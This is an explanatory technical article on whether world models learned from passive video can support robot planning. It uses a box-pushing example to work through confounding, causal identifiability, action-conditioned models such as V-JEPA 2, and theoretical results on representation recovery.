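# Can World Models Trained Only on Passive Video Support Safe Intervention and Planning?

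## What is a world model trained on passive video, and what does planning ask of it?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. For example, given the last few seconds of video from a camera above a table, it predicts the next few, either as images or as an internal description of what is where. Control engineers have used predictive models of machines for decades, but the newer goal is a single model that covers kitchens, warehouses and streets. The main attraction is that a robot can compare the predicted results of several actions before it takes any.

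Such a model needs a great deal of data, and video is the most plentiful record of how physical things move. Nearly all video is passive, meaning that the learner had no influence on what happened and the recording includes no data on the actions taken. A clip of a woman sliding a box along a counter shows where the box went, but it doesn't record how hard she pushed, and no second clip shows her pushing the same box from the other side.

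A robot arm must push a closed cardboard box onto a mark 30 cm away without sending it off the table. Its world model was trained on many hours of video of people pushing similar boxes across similar tables. The arm has never touched a box, and nobody recorded the forces or movements of the hands in the video. Can the arm use this model to plan the push?

Researchers disagree about whether the arm has a world model at all. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition and proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast future states conditioned on actions, from generative simulators, which produce realistic sensory data and need not allow any control. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which producing plausible video is not enough to qualify. That definition excludes any model that cannot take an action as input,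 which settles the question about the arm without an experiment. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, leaves the question open by counting any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Under this broader definition, a model that takes a candidate action as input and predicts its result has a narrower name, action-conditioned model.

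### Pixels or descriptions

Video generators predict images. Many use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until frames appear. Others generate the video in small encoded pieces, predicting each from the ones before it. A box nudged close to a table's edge may stay or fall, so a good generator samples from the possible outcomes, and two runs from the same starting frames can end differently. People can watch the output, so large errors are easy to spot.

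A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, makes predictions without generating images. The most important example for robots is Meta's *V-JEPA 2*. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) cut each clip into small blocks of space and time, hide some of them, and pass the rest through an encoder, a network that turns each block into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, predicts the numbers for the hidden blocks. Training reduces the distance between these predictions and the numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full clip. Using the slow copy guards against the encoder giving every clip the same numbers, which would make them easy to predict but useless.

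A JEPA has less to predict than a pixel generator. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field, where the path of a moving object is predictable but the position of each blade of grass is not. A pixel generator has to predict both. In the box scene, a JEPA can leave out the printing on the cardboard and keep the position of the box. It can also leave out information needed to control the arm, since, as Zhu notes, a learned description may preserve whatever is easy to predict and lose what matters for control. This internal description therefore differs from the latent state, which consists of the actual positions, velocities and other variables that produce the images.

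Filling gaps also differs from forecasting because a hidden block may lie between visible frames, so the predictor can use later frames as well as earlier ones. For this reason, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, treat models like V-JEPA 2, before any further training, as pretraining "rather than complete world models". They classify models by what they predict (images or features) and how they receive controls (not at all, as a sequence fixed in advance, or live during prediction), and find examples of all six combinations. Choosing between a JEPA and a generator therefore doesn't determine whether or how a model takes actions as input.

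### The next frame and the result of a push

A passive model that forecasts images estimates

p(next frame | past frames),

the probability of each possible next frame given the frames so far. A planner needs

p(next state | state, do(action)),

the probability of each next state if the arm, starting from the present one, carries out a given action regardless of what anybody would normally do there. The "do" marks an intervention, an action or variable set from outside. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains P(y | do(x)) as the frequency with which y would occur if someone enforced x across the whole population.

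Elementary probability shows how far apart the two quantities are. For any film,

p(next frame | past) = Σₐ p(a | past) × p(next frame | past, a),

where the sum runs over the actions a that the filmed person might take. The first factor describes people's habits, and the second describes what followed each thing they did. Suppose 100 clips begin with a hand resting against the left side of the box. In 80 of them the person pushes and the box slides right; in 20 the person lifts the hand away and the box stays put. A perfect passive predictor gives the box an 80% chance of moving. That number is correct, and it is as much about people as about boxes. What the planner needs is the figure for a push, close to 100% in these clips, and the figure for no push, close to zero. Zhu's way of putting this is that predictors without an action input implicitly average over the behaviours in their data.

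Video does contain some information about actions. Once the hand in the clip visibly starts to move, the predictor can raise its estimate. But the arm issues motor commands, and the model has no input for those. Even an accurate estimate of the second factor could mislead, because it describes what happened when people *chose* to push. If a confounder, a factor that influenced both their choice and the outcome, was off camera, the result may differ when the arm pushes regardless of that factor.

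### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match with seeing, doing and imagining. In their medical examples, seeing means asking what a symptom tells us about a disease, doing means asking whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin, and imagining means asking, once the headache has gone, whether the aspirin was the reason.

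We can ask three kinds of question about a box being pushed on a table. An observational question asks where the box usually ends up when there is a hand on its left side. An interventional question asks where the box will stop if the arm pushes 5 cm from the left. A counterfactual question asks whether a box that fell would have stayed on the table if the arm had pushed more slowly, with the same box, the same patch of table, and everything else as it was. Answering a counterfactual question requires more than answering an interventional one, because the particulars of a single past event must stay fixed while only the action changes. Planning mainly requires answers to interventional questions. Writers on world models often use "counterfactual" loosely, for any prediction about an action that nobody took.

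Data can answer such a question only if the answer is identifiable, meaning that the data distribution and the stated assumptions together fix it uniquely. For example, measuring only the sum of two numbers does not determine the numbers, however many times the measurement is repeated. If the numbers are also assumed to be equal, one measurement is enough. A larger sample or a larger network cannot make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable. Pearl similarly observes that the influence of causal assumptions in general stays substantial however large the sample, while the influence of ordinary statistical priors tends to fade as data accumulates.

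Suppose two models of the box predict exactly the same films but different results for a shove from a side that no one on film ever pushed. More film of the same kind cannot show which model is right. An extra assumption could, if it were true, and so could one real shove from that side.

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) states as a proposition that a video model's success at passive prediction does not identify how the world would respond to alternative actions, unless further assumptions or interventions are added.

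### What "trained on video" can mean

Three training regimes go under this phrase, and reports of robot successes often blur them.

In the first, the model trains only on video. Examples include the opening stage of V-JEPA 2, which uses over a million hours of internet video, and video generators that haven't been adapted to accept control inputs. After this stage, V-JEPA 2 can predict missing parts of a video, but Assran and colleagues write that its predictions "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions".

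Their second stage adds a small set of recordings with actions. They freeze the encoder and train a new predictor, of about 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of footage from Droid, a collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. For each pair of neighbouring frames, the predictor receives seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Assran and colleagues call the finished model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The second stage uses remarkably little footage, about one hour for every sixteen thousand in the first. The paper calls this footage "unlabeled robot videos" because the training used no rewards, task names or marks of success or failure, but every clip includes the actions. The internet video shaped the descriptions, but all the finished system's predictions about the effect of a command go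 through a network that learned from those 62 hours.

The remaining regime uses recorded actions throughout training. GameNGen, which simulates a video game, predicts each frame from past frames and the player's actions. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA, learns its encoder and its action-conditioned predictor together from pixels.

Recorded actions help a lot, but they do not turn a recording into an experiment. *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that models with internal representations learn to predict what happens next, and that this objective does not separate what an action caused from what merely occurred alongside it. Its remedy uses a simulator to run forward twice from the same saved state, once under an action and once under a reference action, and the model learns to predict the difference. On one model, this lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a control trained on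 exactly the same data. Training this way from scratch made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model avoided that loss. Passive video cannot supply such pairs, because a real scene cannot be returned to exactly the same state and run again under a different action.

Only the video-only regime is strictly passive. If a system trained under either of the other two regimes succeeds, that is evidence about how much action data is enough, but it cannot show that video alone would have been sufficient.

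### One turn of the planning loop

The planner that Assran and colleagues built around V-JEPA 2-AC would suit the box scene with little change. Someone supplies a photograph of the goal, with the box on its mark. The encoder turns the photograph and the current camera frame into descriptions. The planner then draws 800 candidate action sequences at random, and the action-conditioned model predicts the description that would result from each. If a candidate has several steps, the model predicts each state from the one before, and this chain of predictions is called a rollout. A candidate's score is the distance between its predicted end state and the goal. The planner keeps the best candidates, shifts its random draws towards them and repeats, for ten rounds in all. The arm executes the first action of the best sequence, the camera takes a new frame, and the search begins again.

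That comes to 8,000 predicted pushes for each real one. In the reported comparison, each sequence was one action long, and each decision took 16 seconds on one graphics card. The same search with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that the team had fine-tuned on Droid, took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates.

Replanning after every action makes up for a good deal of error. In one reaching test, the highest-scoring movement went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. An arm that takes a new picture and replans after each move will still reach the target. Wu and colleagues warn that frequent replanning can therefore hide a poor scorer. Replanning also can't undo some mistakes, such as pushing a box over the edge.

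Planning with this loop requires more of a model than prediction alone does. The model must accept an action as input, and its predictions must hold for randomly drawn candidate actions, including some that no one on film would try. Assran and colleagues capped each movement at about 13 cm because larger ones lay relatively far from the training data. Most importantly, the predictions must rank the candidates correctly. If a gentle push is better than a hard shove, a blurry forecast that ranks them correctly is more useful for controlling the arm than a sharp one that reverses them. Kim distinguishes predictive sufficiency from control sufficiency, noting that an internal representation can support accurate forecasts and still lack the distinctions needed to determine which action is better.

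A strictly passive model cannot do the rollout step because it has no input for a candidate action. It can instead predict a video in which the box reaches the mark, and an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action from the states before and after it, can supply the commands. Zhu sees two weaknesses in this approach: the robot may be unable to carry out some of the predicted transitions, and several actions may produce similar outcomes. The inverse model must also learn from examples with recorded actions, so this approach still needs more than passive video. Latent actions, which are codes inferred from pairs of frames, are an attempt to avoid that requirement, although someone must still connect the codes to real commands.

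### What would make a plan safe

Part of safety is competence, which we can measure by regret, or how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available. If the arm leaves the box 12 cm from the mark when its best push would have left it 2 cm away, the regret is 10 cm.

A safe plan must keep average regret low and also respect constraints, which are limits it may not break however much it gains elsewhere. For example, the box must stay on the table, the force must stay under a set value, and the arm must not move while a person's hand is within reach. Constraints are needed because an arm that places 99 boxes perfectly and pushes the hundredth, full of glassware, off the table still has low average regret. Regret is needed too, because an arm that never moved would probably satisfy all three constraints without placing any boxes.

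The last requirement is to recognise questions that the model cannot answer. Pearl says any theory of causation should answer some questions, label others "unanswerable", and provide a way to find out which assumptions or new measurements would answer those. A planner needs something similar. Suppose the videos are equally consistent with a box being empty or full. The network will still predict the result of a hard shove, because it returns an output for any input, and the planner will score that prediction like any other. A safe planner would need a way to tell that the prediction is a guess. It could then begin with a two-centimetre nudge, ask a person, or leave the box where it is.

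## Why can watching fail to show what acting would do?

Suppose the closed boxes in the videos come in two weights. Half hold crumpled paper and half hold books. They look identical on camera, but anyone who rests a hand on one can feel which it is. People prefer to push things that will move, so they push 90% of the light boxes and 10% of the heavy ones. Every light box slides when someone pushes it, no heavy box does, and no box moves by itself. In 1,000 clips, split evenly between the two weights, the counts are:

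| The clip shows | Light boxes | Heavy boxes | All boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a push, and the box moves | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| a push, and the box stays | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| no push | 50 | 450 | 500 |

People pushed 500 boxes and 450 of them moved, so P(moves | pushed) = 450/500 = 0.9. The robot arm pushes exactly as hard as people do, but it can't feel a box's weight before it chooses, so it will push light and heavy boxes alike. Half the boxes it encounters are heavy and won't move, so P(moves | do(push)) = 0.5. Weight is the confounder because it affects both which boxes people push and whether those boxes move.

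A planner that relies on the 0.9 will make bad choices. Suppose the arm also has a suction cup that drags a box of either weight to the mark 70% of the time. The planner will always choose to push, and it will succeed 20 percentage points less often than it would with the suction cup.

More footage does not close the gap. With 1,000 clips, the estimate of 0.9 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. With a million clips, the error shrinks to about 0.04 points, but the planner is still estimating the wrong quantity. Imagine a second town where all the boxes weigh the same. People there toss a coin to decide whether to push, and one push in ten fails because the cardboard catches on the table. Film from that town has the same proportions as film from the first: 45% of clips show a push and a moving box, 5% show a push and a box that stays, and 50% show no push. But an arm in the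 second town would succeed 90% of the time, unlike an arm in the first town. The two towns cannot be told apart from the clips, so the effect of a push is not identifiable.

Of every 100 boxes in the film, people pushed 50, and 45 of those moved. The other 50 might all have moved if pushed, or all have stayed, so the film narrows the arm's success rate to between 45% and 95%. That range is still too wide to choose between pushing and the suction cup.

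Confounding can also make the worse action look better. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Doctors gave the drug mostly to patients with a symptom that appeared only in people with natural resistance to the disease. The drug helped those patients but harmed everyone else. If doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one.

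### The causal hierarchy theorem

The boxes illustrate a general problem. To prove this, Bareinboim and colleagues describe the world with a structural causal model. It consists of a set of observed variables, a rule that computes each one from other variables and from unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. For the boxes, weight is a background factor, one rule determines whether people push, and another determines whether the box moves. An intervention replaces a rule with a constant, so the box gets a push whatever it weighs. A complete model therefore determines the answers to questions at all three of Pearl's layers (seeing, doing and imagining).

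A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher. If doing collapsed to seeing, passive data would be enough to answer every question about interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem covers models with finitely many observed variables and no causal loops. Among these, the models in which any layer collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero, which is what it means to say that the layers "almost always" remain distinct. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero chance of being an exception, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being exactly one half.

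Observations alone never determine the results of all interventions. For every causal model, another one produces identical observations but a different result for at least one intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) extends this result to models with infinitely many variables. Experiments, however, can sometimes determine every counterfactual, as when one variable is a fair coin and the other always copies it.

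People sometimes read too much into the theorem. It covers the whole set of interventional questions, so a particular one may still be answerable from the data. It sets no minimum size for the error, which may be negligible. It also compares the true model with every conceivable alternative, and a well-founded assumption can rule out most of them. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as a general impossibility result, and point to methods that recover parts of a causal diagram from observations under fairly mild assumptions. Video provides one such assumption because its frames are ordered, so the sliding of the box cannot have caused the earlier push. But frame order cannot rule out the influence of the hidden weight, which came before both.

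The theorem also doesn't prevent a network trained on film from predicting 0.5. The network might get this right because its design favours the right explanation, or by luck, but the film alone can't be the reason.

### When watching is enough

Suppose a packer puts a red sticker on every heavy box, in full view of the camera. The same film now contains the right answer. To find it, split the boxes by weight, w:

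P(moves | do(push)) = Σ_w P(moves | do(push), w) × P(w | do(push)).

Pushing a box does not change its contents, so P(w | do(push)) is just P(w), the share of boxes with that weight. And among boxes of one weight, nothing is left that influences both people's choices and the outcome. A push that someone chose therefore has the same result as a push from the arm, and P(moves | do(push), w) = P(moves | pushed, w). Substituting both gives

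P(moves | do(push)) = Σ_w P(moves | pushed, w) × P(w) = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.5.

This is the adjustment formula. The naive figure uses the same success rates but weights them by each kind's share of the boxes people chose to push: (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9. Bareinboim and colleagues give the general rule that, if there are no unobserved common causes, the adjustment formula gives the correct interventional answer when the average is taken over all the variables that the action does not affect.

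A planner that can see the sticker doesn't need the average. It can see that the box in front of it has a red sticker and use the suction cup. An action-conditioned model trained on this film would therefore avoid confounding if its internal description keeps the sticker. If a JEPA dropped the sticker, as it may drop the printing on the cardboard, the confounding would return. Adjustment also requires the film to show at least a few pushes of heavy boxes, and the next section discusses this need for variation in actions. Without stickers, a model may still be able to infer weight from motion. *CoPhy* (2019), for example, trained a network to estimate hidden masses and frictions in simulated scenes.

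Watching is also enough when something unrelated to the outcome determines whether an action happens. If people tossed a coin to decide whether to push each box, half the boxes they pushed would be heavy, and P(moves | pushed) would be 0.5. Randomised medical trials work for this reason. Video contains some natural experiments like this, such as a sorting machine that pushes every parcel on a belt or a cat that walks into whatever is on the counter.

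The difficulty is knowing which clips these are. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 clips show a machine that pushes every box and the other 900 show people. Across all the clips, 455 of the 550 pushed boxes move, or 83%, which is still far from 50%. A predictor that can distinguish hands from machines will learn two rates, 90% for hands and 50% for machines. Which rate it uses for the robot arm depends on whether its features group the arm with machines or with hands, and ordinary training on prediction does not determine that. An engineer who knew how the machine worked could pick out the right clips, but would be using knowledge from outside the film.

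The third route is knowledge of the causal structure. Where scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, they can compute the effect of any intervention directly. A diagram showing only which variables influence which is always enough if every common cause is observed, but only sometimes enough otherwise. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same diagram, in which a hidden factor influences both action and outcome. The models match on every observation, yet the same intervention succeeds with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

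### Other people's pushes

A natural reply is that video isn't really passive, because the people in it are acting. Someone who pushes a box is intervening on it, and the internet holds a vast number of videos of such interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, 2023) make this point with an analogy to scientific papers, where the data are still experimental when we read the paper instead of writing it.

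That is true, but it doesn't justify using the 0.9 to predict the result of do(push). All 500 pushes in the table were interventions in the everyday sense, but do(push) requires pushing a box regardless of its weight, and these people felt the box before deciding whether to push. A good scientific paper reports how the experimenter assigned the treatments, while film usually shows what people did without showing why. Here they decided based on the box's weight, which is the confounder.

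Lampinen and colleagues have a better argument. A learner may not need to learn the effect of each action from the data if it can learn how to find out. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) holds that answering a question at one layer of the causal hierarchy requires information from that layer or a higher one. An agent that acts after training can collect that information then.

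The first experiment used five variables linked by a causal graph that changed in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn, watched the effects, and then chose the best intervention to maximize a named variable. The agent learned only by imitating records of the expert. In its training data, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but in the test episodes D was a main influence on E. The agent still ran the experiments, discovered the link, and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of four simpler strategies, two of which used only correlations.

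Further tests used images, and an agent had to discover whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. To do this, the agent needed explanations in words, such as a sentence naming the correct feature. Explanations helped even when the three features were perfectly confounded in the training data, because agents later followed whichever feature the explanations had named. A language model with 70 billion parameters also applied the strategy to a feature that had not mattered in any of its four examples, but only when those examples included explanations or reasoning.

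In the box world, if people on film nudge a box before deciding what to do with it, the arm could learn to do the same. It would push the boxes that move and drag the rest with its suction cup, for a success rate of (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.7) = 85%. That is higher than the rate for either pushing every box or dragging every box.

But the result depends on conditions that passive video does not meet. The agents learned from recorded actions by an expert who experimented systematically, and Lampinen and colleagues found that the agents also had to act at test time, because observing alone was not enough. The causal graphs were also small and free of loops, and the researchers say that passive learning is not as good as active learning. The arm could learn from the film to nudge boxes, but it would still have to nudge this particular box to learn that it is heavy, which does not help a planner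 that must get its first contact right.

### Editing the picture

Another line of work tries to get interventions out of a video model without any actions. In *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a network on ordinary video. Given one complete frame and 10% of the small square patches in the next, the network had to fill in the other 90%. To do this well, it must work out from those few patches how things have moved and apply that motion to everything else.

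After training, someone can copy a patch from the middle of an object, paste it a little to the right and have the network complete the frame. The whole object tends to shift right in the result. Venkatesh and colleagues call such edits interventions and place them on the second rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. By comparing predictions with and without the edits, they recover object outlines and the motion of individual pixels without human labels.

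On Physion, a benchmark of simulated physical scenes, a simple classifier using the network's features predicted whether two objects would touch with 76.1% accuracy. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, reached 73.4%, and a physics model trained on the true three-dimensional positions of the particles reached 76.4%. But this is a test of forecasting. The team judged the edited frames by how closely generated images resemble real ones, which does not measure whether the depicted event would have happened.

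Moving one patch of a heavy box 10 cm to the right produces a picture of a heavy box 10 cm to the right, because the edit fixes the outcome rather than the push. We could instead move the patches showing the hand and let the network fill in the box, but it learned from film in which nine out of ten such hands were pushing a light box. Training penalised squared error, so the ideal output is an average of the possible frames, weighted nine to one towards a box that moves. This is again the conditional prediction P(moves | pushed), even though we intervened on the network's input.

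*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023), which introduced the method, defines a counterfactual prediction modestly, as the network's output on a made-up input, and this definition fits this reading. It also describes a version that takes recorded head motion as an extra input, which adds real action data. In *Climbing the Ladder of Causation with Counterfactual World Modeling*, Vekatesh, Chen and colleagues (2024) claim capabilities "analogous to" Pearl's levels. The analogy is fair as long as no one relies on it for planning.

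*Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (2025) argues that object properties are too entangled in pixels to change one alone, so its method edits an explicit description of the scene before generating the video. That would help with the boxes only if the description included their weight. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) comes closer to a real test. Its method makes a single change to a model's hidden state, runs the model forward for 12 steps, and compares the result with what a simulator produces under the intended change. The comparison has causal meaning because the simulator computes the effect of that change, and ordinary video has no equivalent.

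### When a model's own actions count as evidence

Confounding causes a further problem when a model generates actions as well as predicting them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

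Now the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks at random, since the expert opened each box half the time. But if it then treats its choice as if the expert had made it, it will predict a prize with probability 1 when the true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about what was already in the boxes.

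The error can compound over many steps. In a second example, an expert choosing among five slot machines picked the best one 60% of the time. Ortega and colleagues showed three runs of 20 rounds for each way of imitating this expert. When the imitator treated its own past choices as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs ended up on the best one.

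A rollout in the box world can go wrong the same way. A model that conditions on an imagined push will raise its probability that the box is light from 0.5 to 0.9, and every later step of the rollout will use that inflated probability. The error is worse if a video generator is prompted to show the box reaching the mark. Only light boxes move, so the video will always show a light box, and any commands extracted from it will suit a light box. Ortega and colleagues make this point more generally about planners that condition on a desired goal. Real observations limit the damage, because once the arm has pushed and the camera shows the box in the same place, a model that uses the new frame can correct itself, which helps when a failed push is harmless.

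Ortega and colleagues note that the problem would persist even if the demonstrations included every possible sequence of actions and outcomes, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped how often each one occurred. Their training method needs an expert to show what the right action would have been after each of the learner's choices. They left learning from fixed recordings as an open problem. They also expect hidden knowledge to matter little in many domains, where observations reveal nearly everything the expert knew. Pushing a transparent box would be one example.

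### What robust behaviour requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a planner needs causal knowledge to perform well across a large enough range of changes. It could not rely instead on good habits that happen to generalise.

The changes are local interventions, which set or shift one variable regardless of the others' values, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred. According to the theorem, for almost all decision tasks of the type studied, an agent's optimal choices under all such changes determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its reward, including links between variables the agent never observes. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, an observer can still recover an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret, which is its shortfall from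 the optimal expected reward, as long as the regret is small.

The proof uses the points at which an agent's choice changes. For example, an agent might choose between a prize if a box moves and a certain payment worth 70% of the prize. It knows that with probability q someone will push the box regardless of weight, and that otherwise someone will carry it across the table. The box then moves with probability 1 − q/2, so a good agent will take the certain payment once q passes 0.6. From that switching point, an observer can calculate that a push succeeds half the time. An agent that had learned the 0.9 success rate from film would never switch.

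The theorem shows that an agent that behaves robustly must have causal knowledge, but it does not explain where that knowledge came from. Richens and Everitt state that an agent still cannot learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this means that an agent trained only on confounded film has no guarantee of performing well across all these changes, however large it is. An agent that only has to cope with a few kinds of change can manage with partial causal knowledge. The proofs also cover only tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the environment, such as betting on a box, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like pushing one.

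A sequel does cover actions that change the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, failing at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent. From such an agent's choices alone, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

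√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. This bound does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, because their choices need not contain any information about these probabilities.

The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, which rules out hidden weights. Even with full observation, the recovered probabilities don't determine which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. Richens and colleagues also tested the result on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents learned from records in which a random policy chose every action, and film of people pushing boxes lacks that randomness.

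## What can prediction recover about the state of the world and its response to actions?

Suppose the boxes on film are transparent, so that nothing important is hidden from the camera. A model trained on the film must still recover the latent state from pixels, including where the box is and how fast it is moving, and learn how that state responds to actions. Theorems from 2026 show that a model can recover the state completely and still learn nothing definite about how it responds to actions.

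### Why pictures are hard to unmix

A camera turns a few latent variables, z, into an image of thousands of pixel values, x = g(z), where the learner does not know the rule g. If g were linear and the variables were independent and non-Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) could recover them. Any real camera's rule is nonlinear, and *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) notes that recovery is not guaranteed in general for nonlinear rules.

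In a large set of shuffled photographs of a box on a table, the box's positions might form a round, bell-shaped cloud. Rotating each position about the cloud's centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves the cloud's shape unchanged. An encoder that reports the rotated positions therefore fits the photographs as well as one that reports the true positions, and more photographs will not distinguish the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) describes an even worse problem: for any two variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. If independence is the only test, any single pixel could therefore be mistaken for a latent variable.

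Putting the photographs back in order helps a learner tell the true coordinates from the twisted ones. When a box slides a centimetre straight outwards, it moves a small distance in a straight line in the true coordinates, but in the twisted ones it also swings sideways. Successive positions are therefore less alike in the twisted coordinates, and a learner can detect this difference.

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016) presents an early method that uses time. It cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each moment came from. To do this well, the network has to learn how the behaviour of each latent variable changes over time, which is enough to separate the variables, apart from some simple ambiguities. Hyvärinen and colleagues generalised the idea to any additional observed variable u, such as the time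 or the recent past. Under their theorem, each latent variable can be recovered up to a distortion of its own scale.

The main condition is that u must change the behaviour of the n latent variables in enough different ways, which takes at least 2n + 1 values of u. Hyvärinen and colleagues say this is their only assumption that is not weak or natural. A Gaussian (bell-curve) time series whose statistics never change does not meet the condition.

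### What LeJEPA recovers from pairs of frames

That failing case turns out to be the one where a JEPA does best, if we accept a slightly weaker kind of recovery. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a world in which every latent variable is independent of the others, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and changes from one frame to the next by

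z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9, the next value is 0.9 times the present one plus noise of variance 0.19. Since 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, the spread never changes.

LeJEPA is a training method with two parts. The first pulls the descriptions of neighbouring frames together. If h(z) is the description that the encoder produces when the true state is z, this part minimises the alignment loss

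L = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖².

The second part requires the descriptions to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which keeps the encoder from giving every frame the same description. The method uses no actions, labels or image generation, so it is passive in the strict sense.

Each component of h has variance 1, so expanding the square shows that it contributes 2 minus twice its correlation between neighbouring frames to the mean squared distance between their descriptions. Making neighbouring descriptions as close as possible is therefore the same as making each component as predictable as possible, and we need to find which functions of the state are most predictable.

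The state itself has correlation ρ from one frame to the next. Now take a bent version of it, the quadratic feature z² − 1. Substituting the rule for z′ and averaging over the noise gives

E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1).

So the quadratic feature keeps a correlation of only ρ². The same pattern holds for z³ − 3z, which keeps ρ³, and for the rest of a series called the Hermite polynomials, where the polynomial of degree d keeps ρᵈ. Any feature with finite variance splits into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, and parts of different degree do not correlate with each other, even across frames. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of a feature's variance at each degree, its total correlation is

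w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a feature that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, while a purely linear feature scores 0.9. Since ρ is below 1, its higher powers are smaller, so any nonlinear component lowers the score. The best encoders are exactly those with h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. They invert the camera's mapping up to Q, however nonlinear that mapping is.

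When training nearly minimizes the loss, recovery is nearly correct. Klindt and colleagues bound the average squared error by D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). Here δ is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and ε measures how far the components are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. For the feature above, the loss is 2 − 2 × 0.882 = 0.236 instead of 0.2, so δ = 0.036 and D = 0.036/0.18 = 0.2, which equals the quadratic share. With ε = 0, the bound is 0.24, and the true error is about 0.21.

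### How much depends on the bell curve

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent variables, statistics that do not change over time, and noise that does not depend on the state, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the most predictable features are always linear. In other such worlds, the most predictable function of a variable is still increasing, but not linear. In linear ICA, by contrast, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the method fails.

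The converse applies only to variables that range over ordinary flat space. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to curved spaces, which suit quantities like the direction a camera faces or the joint angles of an arm. If the state is spread evenly over a sphere, and the encoder is trained to spread its descriptions evenly over a sphere too, it again recovers the state up to rotation. In general, the state's coordinates must change more slowly than any nonlinear function of the state. The designer also has to know the right shape in advance. In the paper's experiments, a target of the wrong shape distorted the recovered state.

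On artificial data that meet the theorem's assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 latent variables almost perfectly, with R² above 0.999, where R² is the share of variance explained and 1 is perfect. Their test with a simulated two-jointed arm is more relevant to video. They trained encoders on rendered images of the arm in pairs of poses. When the poses came from the Gaussian rule with ρ = 0.99, R² was 0.95. When the poses came from the arm's movements under a controller trained to reach targets, the true joint angles never explained more than half the variance of the learned description. Predicting the angles from the learned description worked better, with an R² of about 0.8 for each joint at the best frame spacing.

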